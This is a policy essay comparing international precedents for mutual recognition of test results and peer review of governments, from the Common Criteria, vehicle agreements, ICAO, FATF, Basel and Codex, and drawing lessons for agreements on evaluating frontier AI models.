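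Common Criteria certificates state an evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, which indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. Windows 2000 received an EAL 4 certificate in October 2002, based on requirements written for a well-managed network without hostile users. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000. The certificate was accurate, but few buyers would have read the assumptions behind it.

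Until 2014, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) recognised each other's security certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4. Each maker could write its own security target, which sets out what is evaluated, so two firewalls could both have EAL 4 certificates for different functions. At higher levels, evaluators also rely more on their own judgement about where to look for weaknesses. In a vision statement for reforming the arrangement, the CCRA called for "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" results. It proposed that technical communities write common requirements, called collaborative protection profiles, for each type of product.

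The revised Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) took effect in September 2014. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that members recognise certificates that exactly follow one of the arrangement's collaborative protection profiles. A product evaluated against its own security target may hold a certificate at Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4 at home, but other members have to recognise it only up to EAL 2, plus checks on how the maker fixes flaws. Some European countries have continued to recognise each other's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards, where a few specialist laboratories had worked together for years.

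A certificate also applies to one version of a product. The maker can report a minor change and keep the certificate, but a major change requires a new evaluation. A customer may therefore have to choose between the version that a laboratory examined and a newer one with fewer known flaws.

### The two vehicle agreements

In Europe and Japan, a government authority must approve a new type of car before it goes on sale. In the United States and Canada, the maker certifies that its cars meet national standards, and the government can later buy cars, test them and order a recall. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs two agreements to accommodate both systems, described in its *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019).

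Under the 1958 agreement, a maker takes a vehicle or part, such as a headlamp, to a testing body that a member government has designated. If the vehicle or part meets the relevant UN regulation, the government grants a type approval, and other members that apply the same regulation recognise it. Members choose which regulations to apply. In 2019 the agreement had 56 members, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Russia, and 149 regulations.

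The United Nations' *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) does not provide for mutual recognition of type approvals, because the American government issues none for other members to recognise. Its members agree on common performance requirements and test methods, called global technical regulations, which each country puts into its own law and enforces in its own way. The agreement's status list shows 40 parties. The United States, Canada, China and India have joined only this agreement, while the EU, Japan and South Korea also belong to the 1958 agreement, which provides for recognition.

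Legal tradition does not fully explain which agreement each country joined. China requires approval before sale but has not joined the 1958 agreement, while South Korea is a member even though its own system relies on self-certification. Australia is also a member but issues no type approvals, as its representative reminded a UNECE working party in 2026. Canada is not a member but accepts at least one of the UN regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

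The 1998 agreement has achieved less than the 1958 agreement. Its members decide by consensus, while the 1958 agreement requires only a qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU. By 2019 they had agreed on only 20 global regulations. A country that votes for a regulation has to start its national rule-making procedure but doesn't have to finish it. Members adopted a regulation on protecting pedestrians in November 2008, but the US road safety agency did not propose a matching rule until September 2024.

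The latest vehicle rules are the closest precedent for AI. In June 2026, UNECE's forum adopted requirements for driverless cars under both the 1958 and 1998 agreements, with a shared method for validating them (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). Makers must present a safety case and run a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). They must also use credible tests, including simulation and track driving, and the rules provide for monitoring after the cars are on the road (S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that members recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 version, while the 1998 version allows self-certification.

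Nobody knows yet how well recognition will work for driverless cars. The United Nations (2026) received the 1958 version on 28 July, and members have six months to object before it counts as adopted. A Japanese official needs more trust to accept a German official's opinion that a long safety case is convincing than to accept a German measurement of a headlamp's brightness. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

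### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States signed their mutual recognition agreement in May 1998. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that it was working in two sectors, telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). In both, laboratories measure well-defined physical quantities, and regulators were already used to relying on private testers.

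Acceptance of electrical safety tests stalled because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which recognises laboratories that certify workplace equipment, insisted on assessing European laboratories itself. Under the agreement, OSHA was expected to accept laboratories that European authorities had chosen. For medical devices, the FDA and its European counterparts began joint work to build confidence but never completed it. For medicines, the FDA had three years to decide whether European countries inspected drug factories as well as it did, but it had not finished when the deadline passed in 2001.

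The medicines part later recovered. A 2012 law made it easier for the FDA to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another. The two sides signed a new text in 2017, and the FDA then recognised the EU countries in stages, finishing with Slovakia in July 2019. Each side can now rely on the other's inspections for many human medicines and still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. The process took 21 years and succeeded only after officials had watched their foreign counterparts at work and had clear legal permission to trust them.

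### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on one another's work more than most regulators do. The country where an aircraft's maker is based certifies the design to minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, and other countries usually check only selected points before accepting it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its work. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

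The *Joint Authorities Technical Review*, published in October 2019 by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had not had enough information about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had changed the software during development without fully updating the certification documents, and nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system. An early safety assessment used a figure of 0.6 degrees for how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, but the final design allowed 2.5 degrees.

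Boeing employees had also carried out many of the checks on the FAA's behalf. The US House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that this arrangement created conflicts of interest. It also found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic. Several countries had accepted the aircraft, but their approvals were not independent evidence that it was safe, because their regulators relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing.

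Foreign regulators trusted the FAA less after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. The European regulator did its own review and test flights before letting the MAX fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and added its own conditions. Countries still accept most of one another's aircraft certification, but they now look more closely at systems whose failure could cause a crash.

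### How far AI models meet the same conditions

In the arrangements that worked, laboratories tested a stable object by an agreed method, somebody checked the laboratories, and countries stayed free to make their own decisions.

| Arrangement | What laboratories test | Who checks the testers | What each country still decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | A chemical | National inspectors, whom foreign inspectors evaluate | Whether and how people may use it |
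| CIPM arrangement | A travelling standard | Other institutes, by comparison and review | Its own legal limits |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | National certification bodies, which other members assess | Whether to require or buy it |
| 1958 vehicle agreement | A type of vehicle or part | The authority that grants the approval | Which UN regulations to apply |
| 1998 vehicle agreement | Whatever national law requires | Each country, in its own way | Whether to adopt the common rule, and how to enforce it |

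A downloadable AI model would make an excellent travelling standard because every laboratory can have an identical copy and, unlike chemical samples, the copies never degrade. The American, British and Singaporean institutes benefited from this when they compared their results on Llama-3.1 in 2024. But a model that runs only on its developer's computers can change at any time. If testing takes one month and the developer replaces the model three months after release, the results describe the current product for two months at most.

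Car regulators have partly solved this problem. Since 2021 a UN regulation has required carmakers to run an approved process for software updates and to seek new approval when an update affects something already approved. AI developers could follow the same rule if they could tell in advance which updates matter. Engineers can often trace a change in a car's code to its effect on the brakes, but AI developers can't reliably trace the effects of retraining a model. Retesting a small fixed set of dangerous abilities after every update would be safer than relying on the developer's description of the change, which can be seriously misleading, as Boeing's was for the 737 MAX.

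AI only partly meets the second condition, agreed methods, because the Network's guidance leaves out most tests of dangerous capabilities. Metrologists can compare a balance with a silicon sphere because both are used to measure the same defined quantity, but "hacking ability" has no agreed definition. The Common Criteria reform suggests starting with results that different laboratories can reproduce. Countries could accept one another's results on a fixed set of hacking tasks, run with the same tools and number of attempts. They could treat the results of a specialist team's attacks on safeguards as useful information, with no obligation to accept them.

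But fixed tests become outdated quickly in AI. The OECD usually takes years to develop a Test Guideline, and models can master a benchmark in less time. Governments would probably have to agree on both the tests and a procedure for replacing them. The driverless-car rules avoid some of this difficulty by requiring a safety case, but safety cases are much harder to compare than test scores.

AI testing lacks checks on laboratories, but these may be the easiest part of the precedents to copy. An inspector could verify that the logs are complete, that the laboratory tested the version it named, and that the grading software works, even while scientists still argue about what the score means. Testers need not be financially independent either. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, chemical companies pay for most of the tests and often run them. Governments could accept AI developers'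 tests on similar terms if inspectors could see the raw records. However, inspectors would need security clearance to examine tests on biological weapons, and developers would want protection for trade secrets. Regular key comparisons, in which laboratories test the same downloadable model, would add evidence of skill that an inspection of records can't provide.

AI meets the last condition most easily, because a government could accept another country's score for a model's hacking ability and still set its own threshold, just as the EU and the United States keep different limits for atrazine. This works only for tests that involve few value judgments.

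The 737 MAX case also suggests that regulators who accept foreign evidence need to hear quickly when the product changes or the evidence turns out to be wrong, and need enough skill to question the evidence themselves. An AI agreement could require the original tester to report later corrections, serious incidents and changes to the model to every government that relied on its results. It could also let a foreign institute repeat a small part of the test without first having to prove that something is wrong.

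## Precedents for international standard-setting and review of governments

A government that accepts another country's test results also relies on that country's regulator, and regulators vary in skill and in how firmly they enforce their own rules. In aviation, banking and the control of money laundering, international bodies write standards and check whether governments follow them. These bodies publish their findings but cannot fine governments, and most of the pressure to comply comes from foreign regulators and banks that read the results. Nobody audits governments against international food standards, but since 1995 a government that departs from them without scientific grounds has risked losing a trade case.

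### Aviation standards and safety audits

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Its council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, on matters from pilots' licences to runway lights. A country that finds a standard impracticable may keep its own rule but must notify ICAO of the difference so that other countries know. For example, if a standard requires 90 metres of clear ground past the end of a runway strip and an island airport has room for only 60, the government notifies ICAO, and foreign airlines can take the shorter margin into account.

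The right to file differences makes it easier for countries to join, but it relies on them to report honestly. A government may also adopt a standard and then fail to hire enough inspectors to enforce it. ICAO therefore began auditing its members in 1999. Auditors, many of them on loan from national authorities, work through several hundred questions about a country's aviation laws, its inspectors and how it follows up on problems. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. ICAO had audited 187 countries by January 2025 (ICAO, 2025). Anyone can compare the scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

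According to ICAO, countries' average audit score was 67.71% at the end of 2024, and they did worst on accident investigation, at 56.05%. Audits can lead to quick improvement. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023 and drew up a plan to correct the faults. LogistAfrica's *Major Leap in Aviation Safety with 91.45% ICAO Audit Score* (2026) reports that the score rose to 91.45% after an ICAO team returned in April 2026 to check the evidence.

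Canada's ICAO audit score fell from 95 in 2005 to 64 in a later audit. AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit* reports that Canadian airlines and the transport ministry defended the country's record by pointing out that the audit covered the regulator, not the safety of flights. They were right about what the audit covers, which also means that a high score does not show that any one approval, such as the American approval of the 737 MAX, was sound.

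ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, lists 2,862 findings for 2025 and only 985 closed. It also reports 20 completed activities and seven postponements. Some scores are many years old, and the programme's new deputy director sees a need to consider time limits on them. In August 2026 ICAO added questions about how governments oversee airlines' safety management, and it trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper.

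ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other countries can act on its findings. In 2015, after ICAO auditors found serious faults in Thailand's oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its public warning in 2017.

### Money laundering and the grey list

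G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to keep drug money out of banks. It is not based on a treaty and has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its 40 recommendations, most of them through regional bodies. The recommendations include rules on how banks identify customers and report suspicious payments.

In a mutual evaluation, officials from several other countries study a government's laws, visit the country and draft a report, which the FATF's members debate and adopt. The report contains two sets of ratings, one for whether the laws match the FATF's recommendations and one for whether they work, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. Many governments score much higher on the first. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes the FATF's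 president as saying that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness.

The FATF may put a country with serious faults on its "grey list", which means the country has agreed to correct them by set deadlines under closer monitoring. The "black list" is for worse cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and the FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes a typical route off the grey list. Côte d'Ivoire joined the list in October 2024, tightened bank supervision, opened up information on who owns companies, and left two years later after an inspection visit.

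Researchers disagree about how much a listing hurts. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries changed their laws on terrorist financing faster than others, which she attributes to banks treating a listing as a sign of risk. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, who studied records of international bank payments in 2016, found a narrower effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, but their outgoing payments did not change and there was little sign of damage to trade. The effect of a listing is hard to isolate because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

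Some of the harm falls on people who have not laundered money. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing does not by itself require American banks to run extra checks on every customer connected with the country. But a bank that fears a fine may find it cheaper to close the accounts of charities and small money-transfer firms than to investigate them. Some governments have also used the FATF's recommendation on non-profit organisations as a pretext for restricting their critics. The FATF began a study of these side effects in 2021 and revised that recommendation in 2023.

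It is also unclear how well the ratings reflect practice. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by posing as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and sending more than 7,000 emails to firms in over 180 countries. *Global Shell Games* (2014) reports that nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and that firms in tax havens followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on company ownership in 2016 but has never grey-listed it, because the country's other ratings were much better.

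### Bank capital and published grades

Central bank governors from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with losses. Its members now come from 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Under the committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force, so each government has to turn them into national rules.

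The Basel Committee's best-known standard requires banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The first version, from 1988, required capital equal to 8% of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. A $100 million company loan had a weight of 100%, so it required $8 million of capital, while the same amount in mortgages had a weight of 50% and required $4 million. Later versions let large banks estimate many of the weights with their own models.

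Since 2012 the Basel Committee has reviewed whether members adopt its rules on time, whether national rules match the standards, and whether banks get consistent results. Members have a poor record on timing. They were due to apply the final part of Basel III, the rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, from January 2023, but by 30 September 2026 only three quarters had published all the rules and 47% had fully applied them (Basel Committee, 2026).

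The Basel Committee publishes a report on each member that gives the content of its rules one of four grades. In December 2025 it graded British rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", the second-highest grade (Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025)). In 2014 it gave the EU's capital rules the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU exempted many derivatives trades from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption and faced no penalty.

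The third review most resembles an AI evaluation. In 2013 the committee asked more than thirty large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their models' results varied so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from 8% to 12%, depending on whose model it used. The committee has since limited how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement.

Banks lobby hard over these rules. In July 2023 American regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19%, and after an industry campaign a senior Federal Reserve official cut the figure to 9% in 2024. Carney (2025), writing for the American Bankers Association, wants the committee's reviews to judge the substance of rules over their form and give more credit for strict American rules. A country can indeed depart from one clause and still protect its banks better overall,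 but reviewers who accepted this argument would have to judge whether different rules give equivalent protection, which is much harder than comparing texts.

Scholars also disagree about why governments accepted the 1988 Basel standard for bank capital. Ethan Kapstein argued that they mainly shared a fear of banking crises. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors replied in 1998 that American politicians wanted to burden Japanese competitors, whose banks held less capital. A common AI threshold could raise the same suspicion if it happened to apply mostly to one country's models.

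### How food standards gained legal force

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards. Government delegates vote on them, but the evidence comes from separate committees of independent scientists. For a veterinary drug, the scientists estimate how much a person can safely consume each day, and the delegates then set a maximum residue limit for meat or milk.

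Until 1995 a government could ignore these limits with few consequences. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, then made Codex standards a reference point in trade disputes. They are still voluntary, as a British minister told Parliament that October (Hansard (1995)). But as with other international standards under WTO law, a national rule that follows one is presumed lawful, while a country with a stricter rule may have to defend it. Delegates' votes, previously on technical advice, now affected how easily countries could defend their rules in trade disputes.

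### The beef hormone dispute

American farmers have used growth hormones in cattle since the 1950s because treated animals grow faster on less feed. Europeans turned against the hormones after reports in the 1970s of illegal hormone use in French veal and of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. The European Community restricted hormones from 1981 and banned imports of treated meat in 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* says many European farmers also feared cheaper imports. The United States responded to the ban with 100% tariffs on $93 million of European goods.

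International scientists had assessed five of the six hormones and judged them safe if farmers used them properly. In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission voted on residue limits. According to its official record, Spain, acting for the EU's members, moved to wait for a European scientific conference later that year and lost by 28 votes to 31. The United States asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions.

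The same meeting then considered bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Spain again asked for a delay, and this time won the vote by 33 to 31. Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed the first delay but supported the second, while Britain, Iraq and Kenya did the reverse. The European Community's observer complained that the secret ballot on the beef hormones cast doubt on the value of Codex standards, but several European governments dissociated themselves from the remark.

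The European conference concluded that the five hormones were safe under prescribed conditions, but agriculture ministers still kept the ban and tightened the controls, with only Britain opposed, according to The Independent.

The United States and Canada took the case to the WTO. A panel ruled against the EU in 1997, partly because it thought that national rules had to match the protection in the Codex standard. In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body rejected that reading and set out three options for a government:

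- It can copy the international standard and enjoy the presumption that its rule is lawful.
- It can use part of the standard, without the presumption but also without a penalty.
- It can choose a higher level of protection, if a risk assessment reasonably supports the rule.

The Appellate Body took a fairly broad view of what counts as a risk assessment. The assessment doesn't have to quantify the risk or follow majority opinion, and another country or an international organisation may carry it out. It can also consider what happens when farmers misuse a drug. The EU still lost, because its evidence on cancer concerned the hormones in general, and the studies of residues in treated meat had found the use safe. There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, because the United States and Canada declined to submit assessments they described as confidential.

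The EU kept the ban and commissioned new research. In 1999 its scientific advisers reported potential risks to health (CORDIS's *North America must tighten controls on cattle growth hormones, says Europe* (1999)). The same year the WTO authorised the United States to impose yearly sanctions of US$116.8 million and Canada to impose C$11.3 million. In 2003 the EU made its ban on one hormone permanent and its ban on the other five provisional, pending better evidence. In 2008 the ruling in a second WTO case let both the ban and the sanctions continue. The Appellate Body also found that the second panel should not have consulted two scientists who had worked on the international assessments in dispute.

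Under a 2009 compromise, the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States suspended tariffs. Other exporters filled much of the quota, so a 2019 deal reserved 35,000 of its 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years (EUbusiness). The ban is still in force, and the European Commission called its food rules a "clear red line" during trade talks with the United States in 2025 (Food Safety News, *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S*, 2025).

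### Evidence and the risk a public accepts

One expert in the 1998 case, George Lucier, estimated that hormones in beef would give about one woman in a million breast cancer. The Appellate Body multiplied this by the EU's 371 million people and got up to 371 cases, though counting only women would give about half as many. Officials who believed Lucier's estimate could still reasonably disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. An American official could call it negligible in return for cheaper beef, while a European official whose government was already paying to store surplus beef could see no reason to accept it.

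WTO law allows the European choice in principle, but a government must have evidence of a risk before it may refuse to accept that risk. Legal scholars disagree about whether this requirement is sensible. Robert Howse argued in 2000 that it improves democratic decisions by making governments explain the scientific basis of their rules. Vern Walker warned in 1998 that judges could override governments' choices about how to act under scientific uncertainty. The hormone case gives some support to both. The EU had to produce better evidence than it otherwise would have, but a decade of sanctions did not change its policy.

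Later votes followed the same pattern. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean, by 69 votes to 67. This time the EU asked for the secret ballot, and the United States, though on the winning side, said votes should be a rare exception to consensus (USDA (2012)). The limits for bovine somatotropin were still blocked in 2015, despite a third expert assessment (DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015)).

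An AI body would face the same difficulty if it tried to vote on how much help with hacking or biology a model may give. It could leave that decision to governments, as the OECD's chemical-testing system does. As a compromise, a developer could offer a stricter country a separately tested version of a model with stronger safeguards, just as ranchers raise untreated cattle for Europe under the beef quota. This works for models that run on the developer's computers, but not for those that anyone can download and modify.

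### ISO, IEC and their AI committee

ISO and IEC are private organisations, and nobody reviews whether governments follow their standards. The organisations' national members send experts from companies, universities and ministries to draft a text, then comment and vote on it. The committee works towards consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points. A draft normally needs two thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against.

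The process usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The joint AI committee, SC 42, which dates from 2017 and has an American secretariat, allowed 36 months for a single amendment to its standard on AI terminology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). On that schedule, an AI test proposed today would become a standard at the end of 2029. According to the committee's page on the ISO website, consumer and trade-union groups can read its documents, as can MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. But companies can afford to send far more people to meetings. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that countries with well-organised national standards bodies get their way more often, which gave Europeans an advantage over Americans.

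### The bodies compared

| Body | Speed | Members | Source of evidence | If a government falls short | Who has most influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAO | About two years to adopt a standard, then longer to apply it | 193 countries | Accident investigations and audits | Public score; other countries may restrict its airlines | Countries with large aircraft makers and regulators |
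| FATF | Up to ten years between evaluations | About 40, with over 200 following its rules | Visits by foreign officials | Grey or black list; banks become wary | Rich financial centres |
| Basel Committee | Years late on Basel III | 28 jurisdictions | Reviews of national rules; banks' own figures | A low grade | Large banks and their home regulators |
| Codex | Several years; some limits stuck for decades | 188 countries and the EU | Independent scientists, partly using companies' data | Possible WTO case and sanctions | Food exporters and importers |
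| ISO and IEC | About three years | National standards bodies | Experts in committees | Nothing directly | Companies that can send experts |

Open membership slows decisions, though small groups can also be slow, as the Basel Committee's record shows. All five depend to some extent on industry for information. *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*, from the campaign group Earthjustice, claimed that food companies had extensive influence over Codex while consumers had almost none. Codex does keep its scientists separate from its voting delegates, so outsiders can see when a vote departs from the scientific advice. This separation did not stop delegates from voting along national lines.

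### What AI governance could borrow

Several of these methods need little adaptation for AI. Governments could file their differences from a common AI test method, so that officials reading a foreign score would know, for example, that testers had allowed ten attempts instead of one. Foreign experts could examine a national AI institute and rate separately whether it has the right procedures and whether its tests find real problems. The Basel Committee's exercise with identical loans would also work well for AI. When institutes compare results on a shared downloadable model, some copies could contain a hidden dangerous ability, and a published report could show which institutes found it.

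ICAO's detailed standards are harder to copy because they depend on a mature industry. They draw on decades of accident investigations, and ICAO's auditors know what a competent inspector does. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, so an audit today would mostly check documents. ICAO itself had existed for more than fifty years before it began its audits.

Penalties work when countries depend on one another. An airline has to land abroad and a bank has to send money there, so a warning about their home regulator costs them business. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that countries with inadequate AI rules might similarly lose access to powerful AI technologies. This would put pressure mainly on countries that import their AI, and least on the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The FATF's lists have likewise cost small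 economies far more than the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a practical problem as well. The FATF works through banks, and cloud companies could play the same part in AI, but a developer that owns its computers doesn't need an intermediary.

Firmer enforcement requires something closer to a common market. In the EU, the Commission can take a government to court for ignoring a shared rule, and banks in all 27 countries must meet the same capital requirements. No worldwide body has comparable powers, and few governments would grant them to an AI agency.

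Opinions differ on how closely an AI institution should follow these precedents. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed certifying countries on the model of these bodies, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also treats the FATF and ICAO as examples of how to monitor governments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws lessons from aviation and shipping about common standards and accident investigation, but warns against simply replicating existing institutions. The two positions are compatible if governments begin with published reviews and add penalties only after reviewers have shown that they can assess whether an AI regulator is competent in practice, not just on paper.

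## Proposals for AI agreements that rest on evaluation

By December 2026 governments had written one binding treaty on AI and signed two declarations in favour of common evaluations. None of these sets out what must happen when a model does badly on a test. Several proposed agreements would. They differ mainly in whether countries or models are assessed, and in the penalty for a bad result.

### The Framework Convention

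The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessments must consider how people will use the system and how likely and severe the potential harm is, and they must continue throughout the system's life. Parties must require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they find incompatible with human rights.

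This duty is legally binding, but it specifies no test, score or threshold, and it fits frontier models poorly. The convention mainly covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party decides how to address the risks from other private companies, which include all the leading developers. The treaty excludes national defence, and parties may exempt work that protects national security. It therefore applies more clearly to an algorithm that decides who gets a state benefit than to a frontier model's ability to break into computers.

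The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed the convention, but signing does not oblige them to carry it out. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by late 2025. Once it is in force, parties will report to a joint conference, which has no power to fine them.

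### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the Call.

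The Call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

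The word "mandatory" has less force than it suggests, because it appears in the request to companies. The leaders do not promise to pass laws that require testing, though most of them could propose such laws in their own countries. The third request does not specify which capabilities count, who measures them, or what the states should do once they have met.

Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Germany, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

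The Paris text is more specific about evidence. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. They also recognise that the Network can help make results more comparable.

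The repository's usefulness depends heavily on what counts as non-sensitive. The declaration gives particular attention to hacking, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control, and evaluators have the strongest reasons to keep findings on those subjects secret. The repository could end up holding mostly results on less sensitive subjects, while governments exchange the rest privately or not at all. A standard format will help only if it includes test settings, the number of attempts and model versions as well as scores.

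The developers' promises are also hedged. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already lets evaluators in need not change anything. They acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards from downloadable models, but accept no duty to prevent it. Their firmest commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". This adds nothing yet in a country without such standards, but its government could adopt another country's by recognizing them.

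Neither text is enforceable. The Paris Declaration has no deadlines, penalties or monitoring body, and the Call is only an appeal. Still, publishing results in a common format doesn't require enforcement, and by the end of 2027 anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and what is in it. Together, the two lists of initial signatories include eight of the Network's ten members, all but South Korea and the United States. The American absence matters more, because most of the models worth testing are American.

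### A model that breaks into 60 of 100 systems

Developers and the US government have already held back models because of test results, but without any international agreement or say for foreign customers. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government then restricted several models over two months with few published rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

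A hypothetical case shows how the proposed agreements would change this. A Californian company finishes a model that breaks into 60 of 100 test systems, and experts in many countries consider a model seriously dangerous at 50. The company will run the model only on its own computers and wants to sell access to it worldwide next month.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposed that an international body should certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, returned to the idea in a Foreign Affairs essay on 3 December 2026 (Trager 2026). He thinks the body could exist within months because governments would found it by a declaration at a summit, as G7 leaders founded the FATF with one short paragraph.

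Members would agree on standards and write them into national law. The standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision, with a way to stop the process.

It would be easy to check whether a country had adopted the standards, such as a requirement that companies report incidents, because laws are public. To find out whether companies obey, Trager proposes collecting data from the firms that supply computing power and having leading developers share information directly. Evaluators in each country would test the models, and the international body would judge whether the country's regulator made proper use of the results, without inspecting companies itself.

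A country that did not meet the requirements would lose trade. Members could refuse to import AI services whose supply chains include that country, and refuse to export what its developers need. Trager lists Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese chipmaking materials among the possible embargoes. Even the leading AI powers depend on foreign suppliers, which partly answers the worry that trade penalties cannot affect them.

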